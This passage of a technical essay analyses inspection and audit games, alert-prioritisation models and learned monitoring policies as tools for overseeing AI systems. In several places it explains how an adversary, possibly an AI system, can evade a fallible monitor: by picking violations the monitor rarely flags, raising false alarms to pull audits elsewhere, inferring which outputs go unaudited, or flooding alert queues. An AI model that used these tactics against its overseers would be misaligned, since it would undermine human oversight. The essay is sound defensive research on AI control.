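The zero-sum game treats a catch as good for the overseer. In practice, the overseer would usually prefer that the violation had never happened. Michael Maschler introduced a game that assumed this preference in 1966, and showed that the overseer can then gain by committing to a random schedule and announcing it. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The survey chapter *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes it as a natural fit for this kind of game.

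Von Stengel extends Maschler's result to several violations. The overseer announces the same inspection probabilities as before but uses a device such as a roulette wheel to decide whether to inspect, so the overseer cannot change its mind. These probabilities leave the adversary indifferent between acting legally and committing a violation. If the overseer inspected even slightly more often, the adversary would strictly prefer to act legally, and von Stengel shows that in equilibrium it acts legally as long as inspections remain. Once they run out, it commits as many violations as it can.

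The three-period example shows how much this can matter. Keep b = 1 and suppose that a catch now costs the overseer half as much as an escape. The results are:

| | Overseer does not commit | Overseer commits |
|---|---|---|
| Violation escapes | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Overseer catches a violation | 0.20 | 0 |
| No violation | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Overseer's expected payoff | −0.80 | −0.50 |

The inspection probabilities are the same in both columns. Without commitment, if the adversary always acted legally, the overseer would have a reason to save its inspection, and the adversary would then have a reason to commit a violation. Commitment removes this problem because the overseer keeps inspecting at the announced rate even when it expects to find nothing.

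How much of this is deterrence depends on whether the adversary fears the penalty. With b = 0 and certain detection, the adversary waits while inspections remain, because being caught would end the game and remove its chance to violate later without risk. It still violates with probability 1 − m/n, after the last inspection. If inspections can also miss, an adversary with b = 0 violates even when it is certain to be inspected. Deterring a single violation requires d·b to be at least 1 − d, so that the expected penalty at least equals the expected reward from a miss. The penalty must therefore be at least one-ninth of the reward at a detection rate of 0.9, and at least equal to the reward at 0.5.

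The overseer can do much worse if it misjudges how much the adversary fears the penalty. The next table applies von Stengel's formulas to a game with ten periods, two inspections, one violation and certain detection. It compares an adversary that fears the penalty as much as the overseer assumed with one that doesn't care about it at all.

| Penalty factor the overseer assumes | Chance of inspection in first period | Escape probability if adversary fears the penalty | Highest escape probability if it does not |
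|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.92 |

An overseer that counts on a severe penalty saves its inspections for the end, so that the threat lasts as long as possible. An adversary that doesn't fear the penalty can then strike in the first period. If an AI system's motives are unknown, the b = 0 schedule seems the safer basis for a safety claim, because its bound doesn't depend on what the system wants to avoid.

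In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose allocating scarce audits of training data, evaluations and deployed models by using games in which the auditor commits to a strategy first. They draw on earlier uses of such games in physical security, including patrol scheduling at Los Angeles International Airport. They mainly consider human attackers, such as annotators who corrupt feedback data, and say that estimating payoffs remains difficult.

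Kim and colleagues argue that assuming the attacker knows the audit policy is conservative, because a policy that withstands a leak should also do well in milder conditions. This is right for evasion, where secrecy can only help the overseer, but less clear for deterrence. In the three-period example, the overseer does better when the adversary knows the schedule and believes it. An adversary that is unaware of the schedule, or thinks it is a bluff, may commit violations that a credible announcement would have prevented.

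An overseer may also raise a false alarm and accuse an adversary that followed the rules. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) found that announced procedures can still lead to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions.

### Penalties when the overseer cannot commit

Without commitment, raising the penalty may not reduce violations at all. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the standard result for a single round in which each inspection has a cost. In equilibrium, each side's behaviour depends only on the other side's payoffs:

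```
violation rate  = cost of an inspection / inspector's reward for a catch
inspection rate = gain from a violation / penalty
```

Suppose an inspection costs 1, a catch is worth 5 to the inspector, a violation is worth 1 to the violator, and the penalty for being caught is 4. The violation rate is then 20% and the inspection rate 25%. Doubling the penalty to 8 cuts the inspection rate to 12.5% and leaves the violation rate at 20%. A harsher penalty would deter violations if the inspection rate stayed the same, but the inspector responds by inspecting less until violations are worth committing again.

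This can happen in AI oversight when the overseer is also a trained model with its own incentives. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which one language model (the solver) answers questions and another (the auditor) decides whether to audit the answers. In their equilibrium, how often the solver behaves well depends only on what the auditor gains from catching bad behaviour and loses through audits and false alarms. A stronger penalty for the solver only reduces how often the auditor audits.

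They also found that training does not generally settle at this equilibrium, so they used a program that keeps adjusting both models' rewards. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, this reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52%. This is evidence that adjusting rewards can help during training, but it provides no bound against a solver that looks for ways around the auditor.

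Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" narrowly. A model has an incentive to do something only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. On this view, being caught is not a penalty if it never affects training, so the right penalty factor after training would be 0 unless the model cares about what follows being caught.

### Choosing the punishment

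So far the penalty has been fixed, but an overseer may be able to choose it. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) consider a hospital that wants to stop employees from looking at patient records without a good reason. The hospital, as the overseer, can audit one of n targets. It commits in advance to an audit probability p_i for each target and to a punishment x between 0 and 1. The punishment lowers the hospital's payoff by a·x even if it never catches anyone, because harsh rules create a fearful workplace.

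The adversary sees all this and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. For each of the n targets, the overseer works out the best policy that would lead the adversary to attack that target. It then picks the best of these policies.

For a fixed x, linear programming solves each of these problems easily. Choosing x and the audit probabilities together is harder, because the expected punishment is their product. The quality of the policy can rise, fall and rise again as x increases, so a simple search can miss the best x. Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm that gets as close to the optimum as the user wants in a reasonable time. It uses the fact that, at the optimum, the overseer audits each unattacked target either not at all or just enough to make it no more attractive than the attacked one.

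They can't promise an exact answer, because the best punishment may be an irrational number, even with only two targets. Suppose an adversary that escapes gains 1 from attacking the first target or 1/2 from attacking the second, while one that is caught gains nothing and receives a punishment x. It can also choose not to attack. To make both attacks unprofitable, the overseer must audit the first target with probability at least 1/(1 + x) and the second with probability at least 0.5/(0.5 + x). It has only one audit, so the two probabilities can add up to at most 1. The smallest x that allows this is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the overseer then audits the first target 59% of the time. Whether deterrence is worth a punishment this large depends on a.

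Real organisations have more than one auditor, and not every auditor can check everything. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to cases such as managers who audit only their own staff. The main new constraint is that if only three auditors can check a group of targets, the audit probabilities in that group can add up to at most 3. Rewriting the problem with such constraints cut the running time for 200 targets and 100 auditors from 234 minutes to 81.

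They also let the overseer set a different punishment for each target. At the optimum, the overseer sets no punishment for the target that the adversary actually attacks and uses punishment only to make the other targets less attractive. This steers the adversary to where an attack does the least damage. The result depends on knowing what the adversary wants, because a different adversary might attack another target.

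### Many agents at once

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a population of agents, such as people applying for welfare benefits, who each report a private fact about themselves, called their type, and receive a payment that depends on the report. The overseer commits to an audit probability p_k for each report k, and an agent that lied pays a penalty if audited. When several equilibria are possible, the agents settle on the one that is worst for the overseer. This assumption is more pessimistic than the one in von Stengel's leadership game, where an indifferent adversary acts legally.

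An agent that falsely reports k expects to earn

```
pay(k) - p_k · pen(k)
```

whatever its true type. Let u be the highest such amount over all reports. An agent whose honest payment is above u tells the truth, and one whose honest payment is below u lies, choosing a report that earns u. The whole population therefore divides at a single threshold. The overseer sets the threshold through the audit probabilities and decides how many of the low types it is worth paying to keep honest. In one of the simulations by Das and colleagues, where most agents already had the highest type, the best policy was to let everyone claim it.

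The overseer may have no best policy if agents lie when they are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Suppose half the agents have the low type and half the high type. The payments are 1 for the low type and 2 for the high type, the penalty for falsely claiming the high type is 4, and each audit costs 1. If claims of the high type are audited with probability p, a low-type agent earns 2 − 4p by lying and 1 by telling the truth, so it is indifferent when p = 1/4. Above 1/4 everyone is honest, and the overseer's payoff rises towards 15/8 as p falls towards 1/4. At exactly 1/4 the low-type agents may all lie, in which case the payoff drops to 1/4. The overseer can then get as close to 15/8 as it likes but can't reach it.

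Das and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds a policy within any chosen distance of this limit. The overseer should audit slightly more often than the threshold requires. If a modeller checks a protocol exactly at its threshold and breaks ties in the overseer's favour, they could report a payoff of 15/8 for a policy that guarantees only 1/4.

A higher penalty can't hurt the overseer in this model, because the overseer commits to its audit probabilities. If the penalty doubles, the overseer can halve those probabilities, leave every agent's expected payoff from lying unchanged, and pay for fewer audits.

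Das and colleagues prove that an overseer gains nothing by looking at the reports before deciding how much to audit, for example by auditing all the agents who claim the high type when there are many more of them than expected. This holds when each audit has a cost and penalties rise no faster than in proportion to payments. If one report pays twice as much as another, its penalty can be at most twice as large. Any penalty made up of a fixed fee plus a multiple of the payment meets this condition.

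This is because agents respond only to the audit probabilities they face. Any pattern of reports that an adaptive rule can sustain is therefore also an equilibrium under some fixed policy. The adaptive rule can use threats to rule out worse equilibria, but a fixed policy can do nearly as well by auditing slightly above the threshold. Without the condition on penalties, liars may be spread over several reports in the best equilibrium, and the proof fails. The result also covers only audits based on the total number of each report, so it does not apply to audits steered by alerts about individual outputs.

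With a fixed audit budget, the overseer needs more capacity than it expects to use. Take 1,000 agents in the two-type example. If everyone is honest, 500 claim the high type, and slightly more than 125 audits are enough to keep them honest. But if all 1,000 claim it, the same number of audits covers only about an eighth of the claims, and agents gain by lying. The overseer needs a budget of more than 250 audits to rule this out. With a budget of 200, honesty and universal lying are both equilibria, so the overseer has to plan for the second.

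These results assume that audits always find a lie and that no single agent can noticeably change the totals. Das and colleagues leave noisy audits and small populations as open problems. Both matter for AI oversight, where audits miss things and a single model may produce most of the outputs.

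## A fallible monitor that decides what gets audited

Auditors can use a trusted monitor's alerts to decide where to look first. But harmless activity also raises alerts, usually far more than the auditors can examine, and an adversary that knows how auditors prioritise alerts can pick violations whose alerts they rarely examine. Hospitals, banks and network operators have had this problem for years, and researchers have modelled it as an alert-prioritisation game.

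### Auditing a hospital's records

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff open patient records about 1.8 million times on a working day, which sets off more than 30,000 alerts. Only a tiny fraction of such alerts are real violations. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) models the choice of which alerts to examine as a game between an auditor and employees who might misuse the records.

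Each access to a record raises at most one type of alert, for example because the employee and the patient share a last name. The auditor chooses the order in which to check the types and a threshold for each, which is the most it will spend on that type. It can randomize the order, but the thresholds are fixed. The employees know the thresholds and the probability of each order, and each picks the record with the highest payoff. The day's harmless alerts then arrive, and their numbers vary from day to day.

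Let C_t be the cost of auditing one alert of type t, b_t the threshold for that type and Z_t the number of alerts of that type. For a given order:

```
left(t)    = budget - Σ min(b_i, Z_i · C_i)    over types i earlier in the order
audited(t) = min( left(t)/C_t,  b_t/C_t,  Z_t )    rounded down, at least 0
P(t)       ≈ average of  audited(t) / Z_t  over the possible alert counts
```

P(t) is the probability that the auditor examines an attack that raises an alert of type t. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 6 alerts of type A and 8 of type B, that the budget covers 8 audits and that the threshold for each type is 5 audits. If A comes first, the auditor examines 5 of the 6 A alerts and has 3 audits left for B. If B comes first, it examines 5 of the 8 B alerts and 3 of the 6 A alerts. An attacker who knew that A came first would raise a B alert and face an audit with probability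 3/8. If the auditor instead picks the order by tossing a fair coin, the probability of an audit is 1/2 for a B alert and 2/3 for an A alert.

The attacker's expected gain is

```
(1 - P) · benefit  -  P · penalty  -  cost of the attack
```

and the auditor tries to make the attackers' total gain as small as possible. Yan and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of alert types grows. The proof uses the knapsack problem, where the task is to pack the most valuable items under a weight limit. Auditing a type of alert uses up budget, like weight, and stops the attackers who rely on that type, which is the value.

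They therefore used a shortcut that starts with high thresholds and lowers them step by step. To test it, they built a small case with 5 employees, 8 files and 4 alert types, and found the optimum by trying every combination of thresholds. The shortcut came within about 1% of the optimum after trying 2.5% of the combinations. The best policy always mixed several orders.

The hospital test used logs from 28 working days in 2017 and a sample of 50 employees and 50 patients. The seven alert types covered relatives, neighbours and colleagues, and produced about 420 alerts a day on average. With a budget of 90 audits or more, the model predicted that no employee would attack. In a second test, on 1,000 credit applications, the predicted loss also fell to zero as the budget grew. Auditing the most damaging alert types first did very badly in both tests, because attackers could predict it.

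The deterrence depends on the penalty, and Yan and colleagues say they chose the payoffs ad hoc. They set the penalty at 15 and the cost of an attack at 1. An attack worth 10 then no longer has a positive expected payoff once the audit probability reaches 0.36. With no penalty, the probability would have to reach 0.9.

A more serious gap is that Yan and colleagues' model leaves out attacks that raise no alert. It treats every access without an alert as benign and ties the benefit of an attack to the type of alert it raises. An employee who misused records without triggering an alert would therefore gain nothing in the model, although in a real hospital this would be the best attack available.

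In *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019), alerts instead arrive one at a time, and the auditor immediately decides whether to warn the user and whether to audit the access at the end of the day. A warning lets an attacker back out, so it may prevent some violations that the auditor lacks the budget to catch. But the auditor can only warn users whose access triggered an alert.

### Two learned policies

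A fixed order can't adapt to the alerts that arrive on a particular day. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) lets the defender see the alerts before deciding how to divide its budget. The game runs over many periods. In each period, the attacker chooses which attacks to launch, the attacks and normal traffic raise alerts, and the defender investigates some of them. The defender catches an attack if it investigates any alert that the attack raised.

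The defender sees only how many alerts of each type are waiting. The attacker sees the whole state, including past investigations, and knows the defender's randomized policy but not the outcome of its next draw. This is a cautious assumption because it gives the attacker the information advantage.

Each side's policy is a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. The defender's network takes the alert counts and returns a share of the budget for each alert type, and the attacker's network returns a probability for each attack. There are infinitely many such policies, so Tong and colleagues used the double oracle method because they could not put every policy in a table and solve it.

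### The double oracle method

McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced the method for problems such as planning a robot's path when an opponent decides where to put the sensors. It solves a large game by growing a small one:

1. Start with one or a few policies for each side.
2. Work out the payoff for every pair of policies and solve the resulting table by linear programming. This gives each side a random mixture of its current policies.
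3. For each side, search all its possible policies for the best response to the other side's mixture. The program that does this is called an oracle.
4. If neither best response improves on the current mixtures, stop. Otherwise add the new policies to the table and go back to step 2.

A game with three tasks, one perfect audit and exact oracles illustrates the method. The adversary plants a violation in one task without knowing which one the overseer will audit.

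| Round | Overseer's policies | Adversary's policies | Escape probability in the small game | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audit 1 | Violate 1 | 0 | Violate 2 |
| 2 | Audit 1 | Violate 1, 2 | 1 | Audit 2 |
| 3 | Audit 1, 2 | Violate 1, 2 | 1/2 | Violate 3 |
| 4 | Audit 1, 2 | Violate 1, 2, 3 | 1 | Audit 3 |
| 5 | Audit 1, 2, 3 | Violate 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | None |

The method ends at 2/3, the correct value for one audit and three tasks. In this small game it has to add every policy. It saves work in large games where the best mixtures use only a few policies, although in some games the number of rounds grows exponentially.

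### What the stopping point proves

If both oracles are exact, the last step proves that the mixtures are in equilibrium in the full game, because each oracle has searched every policy open to its side and found none better.

Suppose, however, that the adversary's oracle in round 3 misses "violate 3". The overseer is auditing task 1 or task 2 with equal probability, and neither oracle finds an improvement, so the method stops and reports an escape probability of 1/2. The true worst case for that audit policy is 1, since the overseer never audits task 3, but the output would look the same as a correct result.

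Tong and colleagues used learned oracles, which can miss things in this way. They note that their process may not converge, because there are infinitely many policies, but in their experiments it stopped within 15 rounds. It stopped because training had found no better reply for either side, whereas an exhaustive search would have to show that no better reply exists.

According to *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026), an oracle that returns exact best responses gives an exact equilibrium, and one that returns responses within a known distance of the best gives an approximate equilibrium. A learned oracle with no error bound gives only what the paper calls an "empirical equilibrium".

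For a safety claim, mistakes by the adversary's oracle matter more than mistakes by the overseer's. A policy missed by the overseer's oracle means that a better protocol may exist, but the bound on the current one still holds, whereas the bound may be wrong if the adversary's oracle misses a policy. In the game that Frost and colleagues study, the attackers' oracle is exact because it picks from only three routing rules. When their defence cuts the number of captured flags to zero, the result holds against those three rules, but attackers using a different rule might still capture flags.

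It is hard to predict how much a learned attacker will miss. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) tested trained opponents against simple poker strategies whose exact weaknesses could be calculated. The trained opponent won 98.9% of what a perfect opponent would win against a player who acts at random, but only 69% against a player who always calls. An older method with built-in poker knowledge won about 65% against the random player and 99% against the caller. Without the exact answer, nobody could have known which method's result to trust for which player.

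The payoffs in the table can be wrong too, since they usually come from a limited number of simulations. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) starts from a known result that, at an equilibrium of the estimated table, neither side can gain more than twice the largest payoff error by switching strategies. The paper tightens this bound by counting each error only to the extent that the opponent plays the strategy concerned. Such bounds cover only the policies already in the table, so they don't account for a policy that the oracle never proposed.

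A model checker could in principle close the gap. Once the defender's policy is fixed, Tong's attacker, who sees everything, faces an ordinary Markov decision process. But the network case study has seven alert types, each producing between 1,600 and 44,100 false alerts per half hour, so there are more than 10^27 possible combinations of counts. A modeller would have to group the counts into broad bands or shrink the network before running the checker.

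### What the learned policies achieved

The network study used recorded traffic and Suricata, a widely used program that raises alerts when traffic matches known patterns. Tong and colleagues scaled normal traffic up to the size of a larger network, where it raised about 92,000 alerts per half hour. With enough budget to investigate 1,000 alerts, the learned policy lost about half as much as one that spread the budget evenly. Following Suricata's priority ranking did worse than both, again because it was predictable.

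In a second study, on credit card fraud, the learned policy usually beat the alternatives by at least 25%. One alternative, the method of Yan and colleagues, beat the learned policy by 8% to 13%, but only when the attacker simply went for the most damaging frauds.

Chavali, Gupta and Saxena (2022), in *SAC-AP*, later ran the same game on the same two cases with a different learning algorithm and reported losses up to 30% lower. The earlier stopping point was therefore probably not the best the defender could do. However, they also trained the attackers with the new algorithm, so some of the drop may have come from weaker attackers. Testing each defence against the strongest attackers from both studies would separate the two explanations.

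The recorded traffic that Tong and colleagues used contained eight classes of attack. One of them, distributed denial of service, set off none of Suricata's alerts, so they left it out of the game. This makes sense for comparing ways to rank alerts, since no ranking could have helped. But the resulting figures don't measure how safe the network is against an attacker who can choose that class.

### Ten outputs and two audits

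A small example shows how much such gaps matter. An AI system produces ten outputs, one of which is bad. The overseer can audit two, and auditing a bad output always reveals that it is bad. The monitor flags each harmless output with probability 0.1 and the bad one with probability d, the detection rate. The overseer audits flagged outputs first, choosing at random if there are more than two, and uses any remaining audits on randomly chosen unflagged outputs.

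The result depends on how many of the nine harmless outputs the monitor flags by mistake:

| False alarms | Probability | Chance of auditing the bad output if flagged | Chance if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.387 | 1 | 2/10 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 1 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 0.172 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 0.008 | about 0.39 | 0 |

Weighting each row by its probability gives 0.915 for a flagged bad output and 0.121 for an unflagged one. The overall chance of auditing the bad output is therefore

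```
0.915 · d  +  0.121 · (1 - d)
```

At a detection rate of 0.8, the chance of catching the violation is 0.756. Auditing at random without a monitor gives 0.2 by the audit-budget formula, so the monitor nearly quadruples the chance.

Now suppose the adversary can choose what kind of bad output to produce, and the detection rate for some kinds is only 0.3. The chance that the bad output is audited falls to 0.359. If the monitor never flags one kind, the chance falls to 0.121, which is worse than auditing at random because false alarms draw audits towards harmless outputs.

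The monitor does no better than random auditing when its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, here 0.1. It then flags every output with the same probability, so a flag carries no information and the bad output has the same 2 in 10 chance of being audited as any other. If the detection rate is lower, a flag is evidence that an output is harmless, and the overseer is less likely to audit the bad output than if it chose at random.

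The adversary may also partly control the false-alarm rate, since the same system may write the harmless outputs. If it can make enough of them look suspicious to raise that rate to 0.3, the chance of an audit drops from 0.756 to 0.491 for a bad output with a detection rate of 0.8, and from 0.121 to 0.025 for one that the monitor never flags.

### Average and chosen detection rates

A developer would normally measure the detection rate by planting violations in a test set and counting how many the monitor flags. Suppose the test set has 90 violations of a common kind, of which the monitor catches 80, and 10 of a rare kind, of which it catches none. The average detection rate is 0.8, and the formula then gives 0.756. An adversary that uses the rare kind faces an audit probability of about 0.121.

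As with the adversary that waited for a hard task, the average detection rate over randomly chosen violations understates the risk, because the guarantee depends on the lowest detection rate among the outputs the adversary could choose. If the overseer could show that this lowest rate is at least 0.3 and that the false alarm rate stays at 0.1, then 0.359 would be a valid bound. A larger test set would give a more precise estimate of the average, but not of the lowest rate, and the measurement would still leave out any kind of violation that nobody thought to include.

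This matters less if the adversary can't tell which outputs the monitor handles badly, because it would then have to guess, and its results would be closer to the average. But a system that learns which of its past outputs passed without an audit could work out some of the weak spots, so a safety claim that assumes it doesn't know them needs separate evidence. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about filters for training data, arguing that treating detection as a fixed classification task encourages attackers to design inputs that fall just below the threshold. They also argue that reviewers should spend their time where the worst outcomes are, which may not be where errors are most frequent.

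### Reserving some audits for random selection

One reply is to keep part of the budget out of the monitor's hands. In the ten-output example, the overseer could let one audit follow the flags and use the other on a random choice from the remaining nine outputs. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the chance of auditing the bad output becomes:

| Detection rate for the bad output | Both audits follow the flags | One follows the flags, one is random | Both are random |
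|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.756 | 0.581 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.359 | 0.309 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.121 | 0.146 | 0.2 |

Reserving one audit for a random output here lowers the chance of catching a violation by about 17 percentage points if the monitor usually detects it, and raises the chance by only 2.5 points if the violation is invisible to the monitor. The benefit is small because the flag-first rule already audits some unflagged outputs at random when there are few flags. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3, flags usually use up both audits under that rule, so the reserved audit helps more. It raises the chance of catching an invisible violation from 0.025 to 0.115, but lowers the chance of catching a violation with a detection rate of 0.8 from 0.491 to 0.342.

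All three rules give the same result when the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so random audits improve the odds only against violations whose detection rate is lower than that. An overseer with good evidence that no such violations exist should follow the flags. An overseer with no lower bound on the detection rate gets its best guarantee, 0.2, by ignoring the monitor. Splitting the budget is a compromise for an overseer that trusts its monitor but can't prove the trust is justified.

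Random audits can also reveal violations that the monitor misses, which the overseer would never find by examining only flagged outputs. Lanier and colleagues had the same problem when they used a model to choose which pairs of strategies to simulate. They proved that they had to choose some pairs at random, because the model can fail to distinguish strategies with very different payoffs. A monitor can likewise give a harmless output and a harmful one the same score.

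In repeated play, a good monitor can reduce the number of random audits needed for deterrence. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) considers an overseer that audits at a baseline rate and audits more often as suspicion builds up. In its example, the baseline rate needed to keep the adversary honest is 0.370 if the suspicion signal has no weight. A moderate weight lowers this rate to 0.145, and a larger weight lowers it to zero. But this reduction depends on cheating being likely to raise suspicion. If the adversary could cheat without changing the signal, an overseer with a baseline of zero would never audit it.

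## A learned policy for a military alert queue

An adversary can also defeat a monitor by triggering more alerts than its analysts can inspect. As the backlog grows, analysts rush their checks or stop making them, and a real attack is more likely to go unnoticed. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested one defence against this, a policy trained by reinforcement learning to decide when a security operations centre should call in extra analysts. Some of the same researchers had developed the policy with the US Army Research Laboratory. Because US defence agencies might deploy it, the team tried to break it first.

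### The queue

About 1,919 alerts arrive at the centre in an average hour, and the regular analysts can inspect 1,920. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the study, bases the second figure on ten analysts who spend 80% of their time on alerts and take 15 seconds to inspect each one. The inspection is only a quick first check to decide whether an alert needs a detailed investigation.

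The regular analysts therefore shorten the queue by about one alert an hour. If 1,000 extra alerts arrived, they would need roughly 1,000 hours, or six weeks, to clear them, so in practice almost every extra alert needs an extra inspection. The centre has a budget of 28,800 extra inspections for each two-week staffing period of 336 hours, and can use at most 2,400 of them in an hour.

The centre aims for an average wait of an hour or less and treats anything over four hours as unacceptable. A backlog of 1,175 alerts corresponds to a one-hour wait and a backlog of 4,350 to a four-hour wait. Shah and colleagues turned this into a cost between 0 and 1:

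```
f(backlog) = 0                            up to 1,175 alerts
f(backlog) = (backlog - 1,175) / 3,175    in between
f(backlog) = 1                            from 4,350 alerts
```

Each hour, the learned policy sets the number of inspections to add based on the backlog, the hours left and the extra inspections left. During its original training, the extra alerts came at random, with no opponent choosing when to send them.

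### A game about the worst hour

In the game that Shah and colleagues built on this queue, the adversary decides each hour how many extra alerts to send, up to a total budget of its own. The backlog then changes as follows:

```
next backlog = backlog + normal alerts + adversary's alerts
               - regular inspections - extra inspections
```

The adversary sees everything, including how many extra inspections the overseer has left. The overseer sees the backlog but not how many alerts the adversary has sent or still holds, so the game is partially observable. The payoff is the highest hourly loss over the two weeks, because the centre's operators wanted to keep the longest wait as short as possible.

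Most stochastic games add up payoffs over time, but Shah and colleagues score theirs by its worst hour, so they needed a minimax theorem that also covers a maximum. *On values of repeated games with signals* (Gimbert, Sorin and colleagues, 2014) provides one. It guarantees that the overseer has a strategy that limits the expected worst-hour loss to at most the game's value V, or to within any chosen margin above V, whatever the adversary does within the model.

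The theorem guarantees little if V is 1, because even the best strategy would then let the wait reach four hours. It also doesn't identify the strategy, which may depend on the whole history of backlogs, whereas the learned policy reacts only to the current state.

To calculate V, Shah and colleagues assumed that the regular analysts always inspect exactly 1,920 alerts an hour. The result then depends on the two budgets. If the adversary has 4,800 more alerts than the overseer has extra inspections, it can send 2,400 an hour for the first 14 hours. Even if the overseer uses all its extra inspections, at least 4,210 alerts remain with probability 0.998, which means a wait of almost four hours.

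If the adversary's budget is no larger than the overseer's, a simple rule works. The overseer picks a threshold B, and whenever the backlog exceeds B, it adds just enough inspections to bring the backlog back to B. As long as normal traffic alone would have stayed below B, this rule never uses more inspections than the adversary has sent alerts. Normal traffic may exceed B by chance, and the proof counts that as a complete failure. With N = 336 hours and μ = 1,920 inspections an hour, the bound is:

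```
expected cost of the worst hour  ≤  1 - (1 - f(B)) · (1 - 1/B)^(N·μ/B)
```

For B = 1,500 this is about 0.33, and roughly three quarters of it is the allowance for chance surges. (The published formula has a plus sign in front of f(B), but the proof and the published example of "around −0.3" both need a minus.)

### The attacks

Shah and colleagues developed the game to explain a surprising result. They had kept the learned policy fixed and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to increase the backlog. The adversary had a budget of 28,800 alerts, the same as the overseer's, and could send at most about 2,057 a day. It learned to send each day's allowance at the start of the day. In 500 simulated runs, the wait never rose above two hours.

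Without the daily cap, the adversary sent everything in the first few hours. Under the learned policy, the wait still stayed below three hours in the worst run, and below two hours 97% of the time. The simple rule did worse. With its threshold set at a two-hour wait, the backlog climbed to between three and four hours before recovering.

The outcome changed when the adversary could send 10% more alerts than the overseer had extra inspections. Even with a daily cap, the adversary then pushed the wait above four hours 22% of the time. The extra 10% is 2,880 alerts, which raises the normal backlog from about 1,175 to about 4,055. That is close enough to the limit that a busy period can push the backlog over it.

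Until then, the adversary had obeyed a restriction from the original model. The restriction reflected a real constraint on how the overseer could use its staff, but a real adversary would have no reason to respect it. Shah and colleagues dropped the restriction and trained a new adversary, with the daily cap in place and a budget equal to the overseer's. This adversary provoked the overseer into using more inspections than the adversary had sent alerts. The overseer ran out of inspections before the two weeks were over, and the wait exceeded four hours for 12% of the time, or about 40 hours in each two-week period.

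The simple rule held up well against the same kind of attack. A more aggressive version of the rule, which cut the backlog to the one-hour level each time it crossed the threshold, ran out of inspections, as the learned policy had. The learned policy beat the simple rule while the restriction was in place, but the simple rule was safer without it.

Shah and colleagues then added the new attack to the overseer's training, retrained the policy, and trained another adversary against the result. They planned to repeat this until no attack succeeded, but one round was enough. The procedure resembles the double oracle method but produces a single policy instead of a random mixture of policies. The retrained policy let the backlog grow further before it responded. It kept the wait below two hours 95% of the time and below three hours the rest of the time. They found no further harmful strategy,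 even when they loosened the same restriction by different amounts.

### How far the evidence goes

Shah and colleagues call this evidence that the retrained policy is robust to any adversary, which seems too strong. The 500 runs test the policy against one adversary under different chance events, and a trained adversary only approximates the worst case, as it did in the poker tests by Timbers and colleagues.

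The training goal is another reason for doubt. The adversary earned a reward each hour for a large backlog, plus a bonus for holding alerts in reserve. Reinforcement learning normally maximises the total reward over time, while the centre's requirement concerns the worst hour. An attack that broke the four-hour limit once and then faded would violate the requirement but could score poorly, so even perfect training might have missed it.

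An exhaustive search would remove these doubts, but the model is too large for one. It has about 10^15 states, counting every backlog up to 4,350, every hour and every possible level of both budgets. A modeller would have to round the numbers, which is safe only if any error favours the adversary, because careless rounding can remove some of the adversary's moves.

However, neither a model checker with unlimited memory nor a better-trained adversary would have found the failure in the first model, because it did not allow the moves that broke the policy. The team found the attack because they questioned that model.

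Shah and colleagues draw a similar lesson about their theorem, writing that an attacker can succeed "in spite of the theoretical defense guarantee". This criticism of the theorem is slightly unfair. The proof of a low cost is for the simple rule, which survived the new attack in simulation even though the proof no longer applied. The learned policy and the aggressive rule failed, and neither had a proof. The theorem showed only that a robust policy existed under the same restriction, so it was a mistake to treat it as an explanation of why the learned policy was robust.

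A modeller can guard against this by listing every restriction on the adversary and asking what enforces it in the real system. If nothing does, the modeller should remove the restriction and run the check again. If the bound still holds, it does not depend on that restriction. Restrictions on the overseer are less dangerous, because a real overseer with more options than the model allows can ignore the extra options and keep the guarantee.

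After the retraining, the adversary could still attack only by adding alerts. Staff absences and sensor failures happened by chance, though a real attacker might cause some of them. Shah and colleagues also report no test of the retrained policy against an adversary without the daily cap. The model uses the length of the wait as a proxy for the chance of missing an intrusion, and does not include intrusions themselves.

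The limit on the adversary's budget is probably the most important restriction. The good results assume that the adversary can send no more extra alerts than the overseer can inspect, and when it could send 10% more, the four-hour limit was broken. Each alert takes 15 seconds of an analyst's time, and an attacker with a script can probably trigger one in much less time. The overseer of an AI system may be better placed, because it can often cap the number of outputs the system produces. The overseer then enforces the budget, so the modeller doesn't have to guess it.

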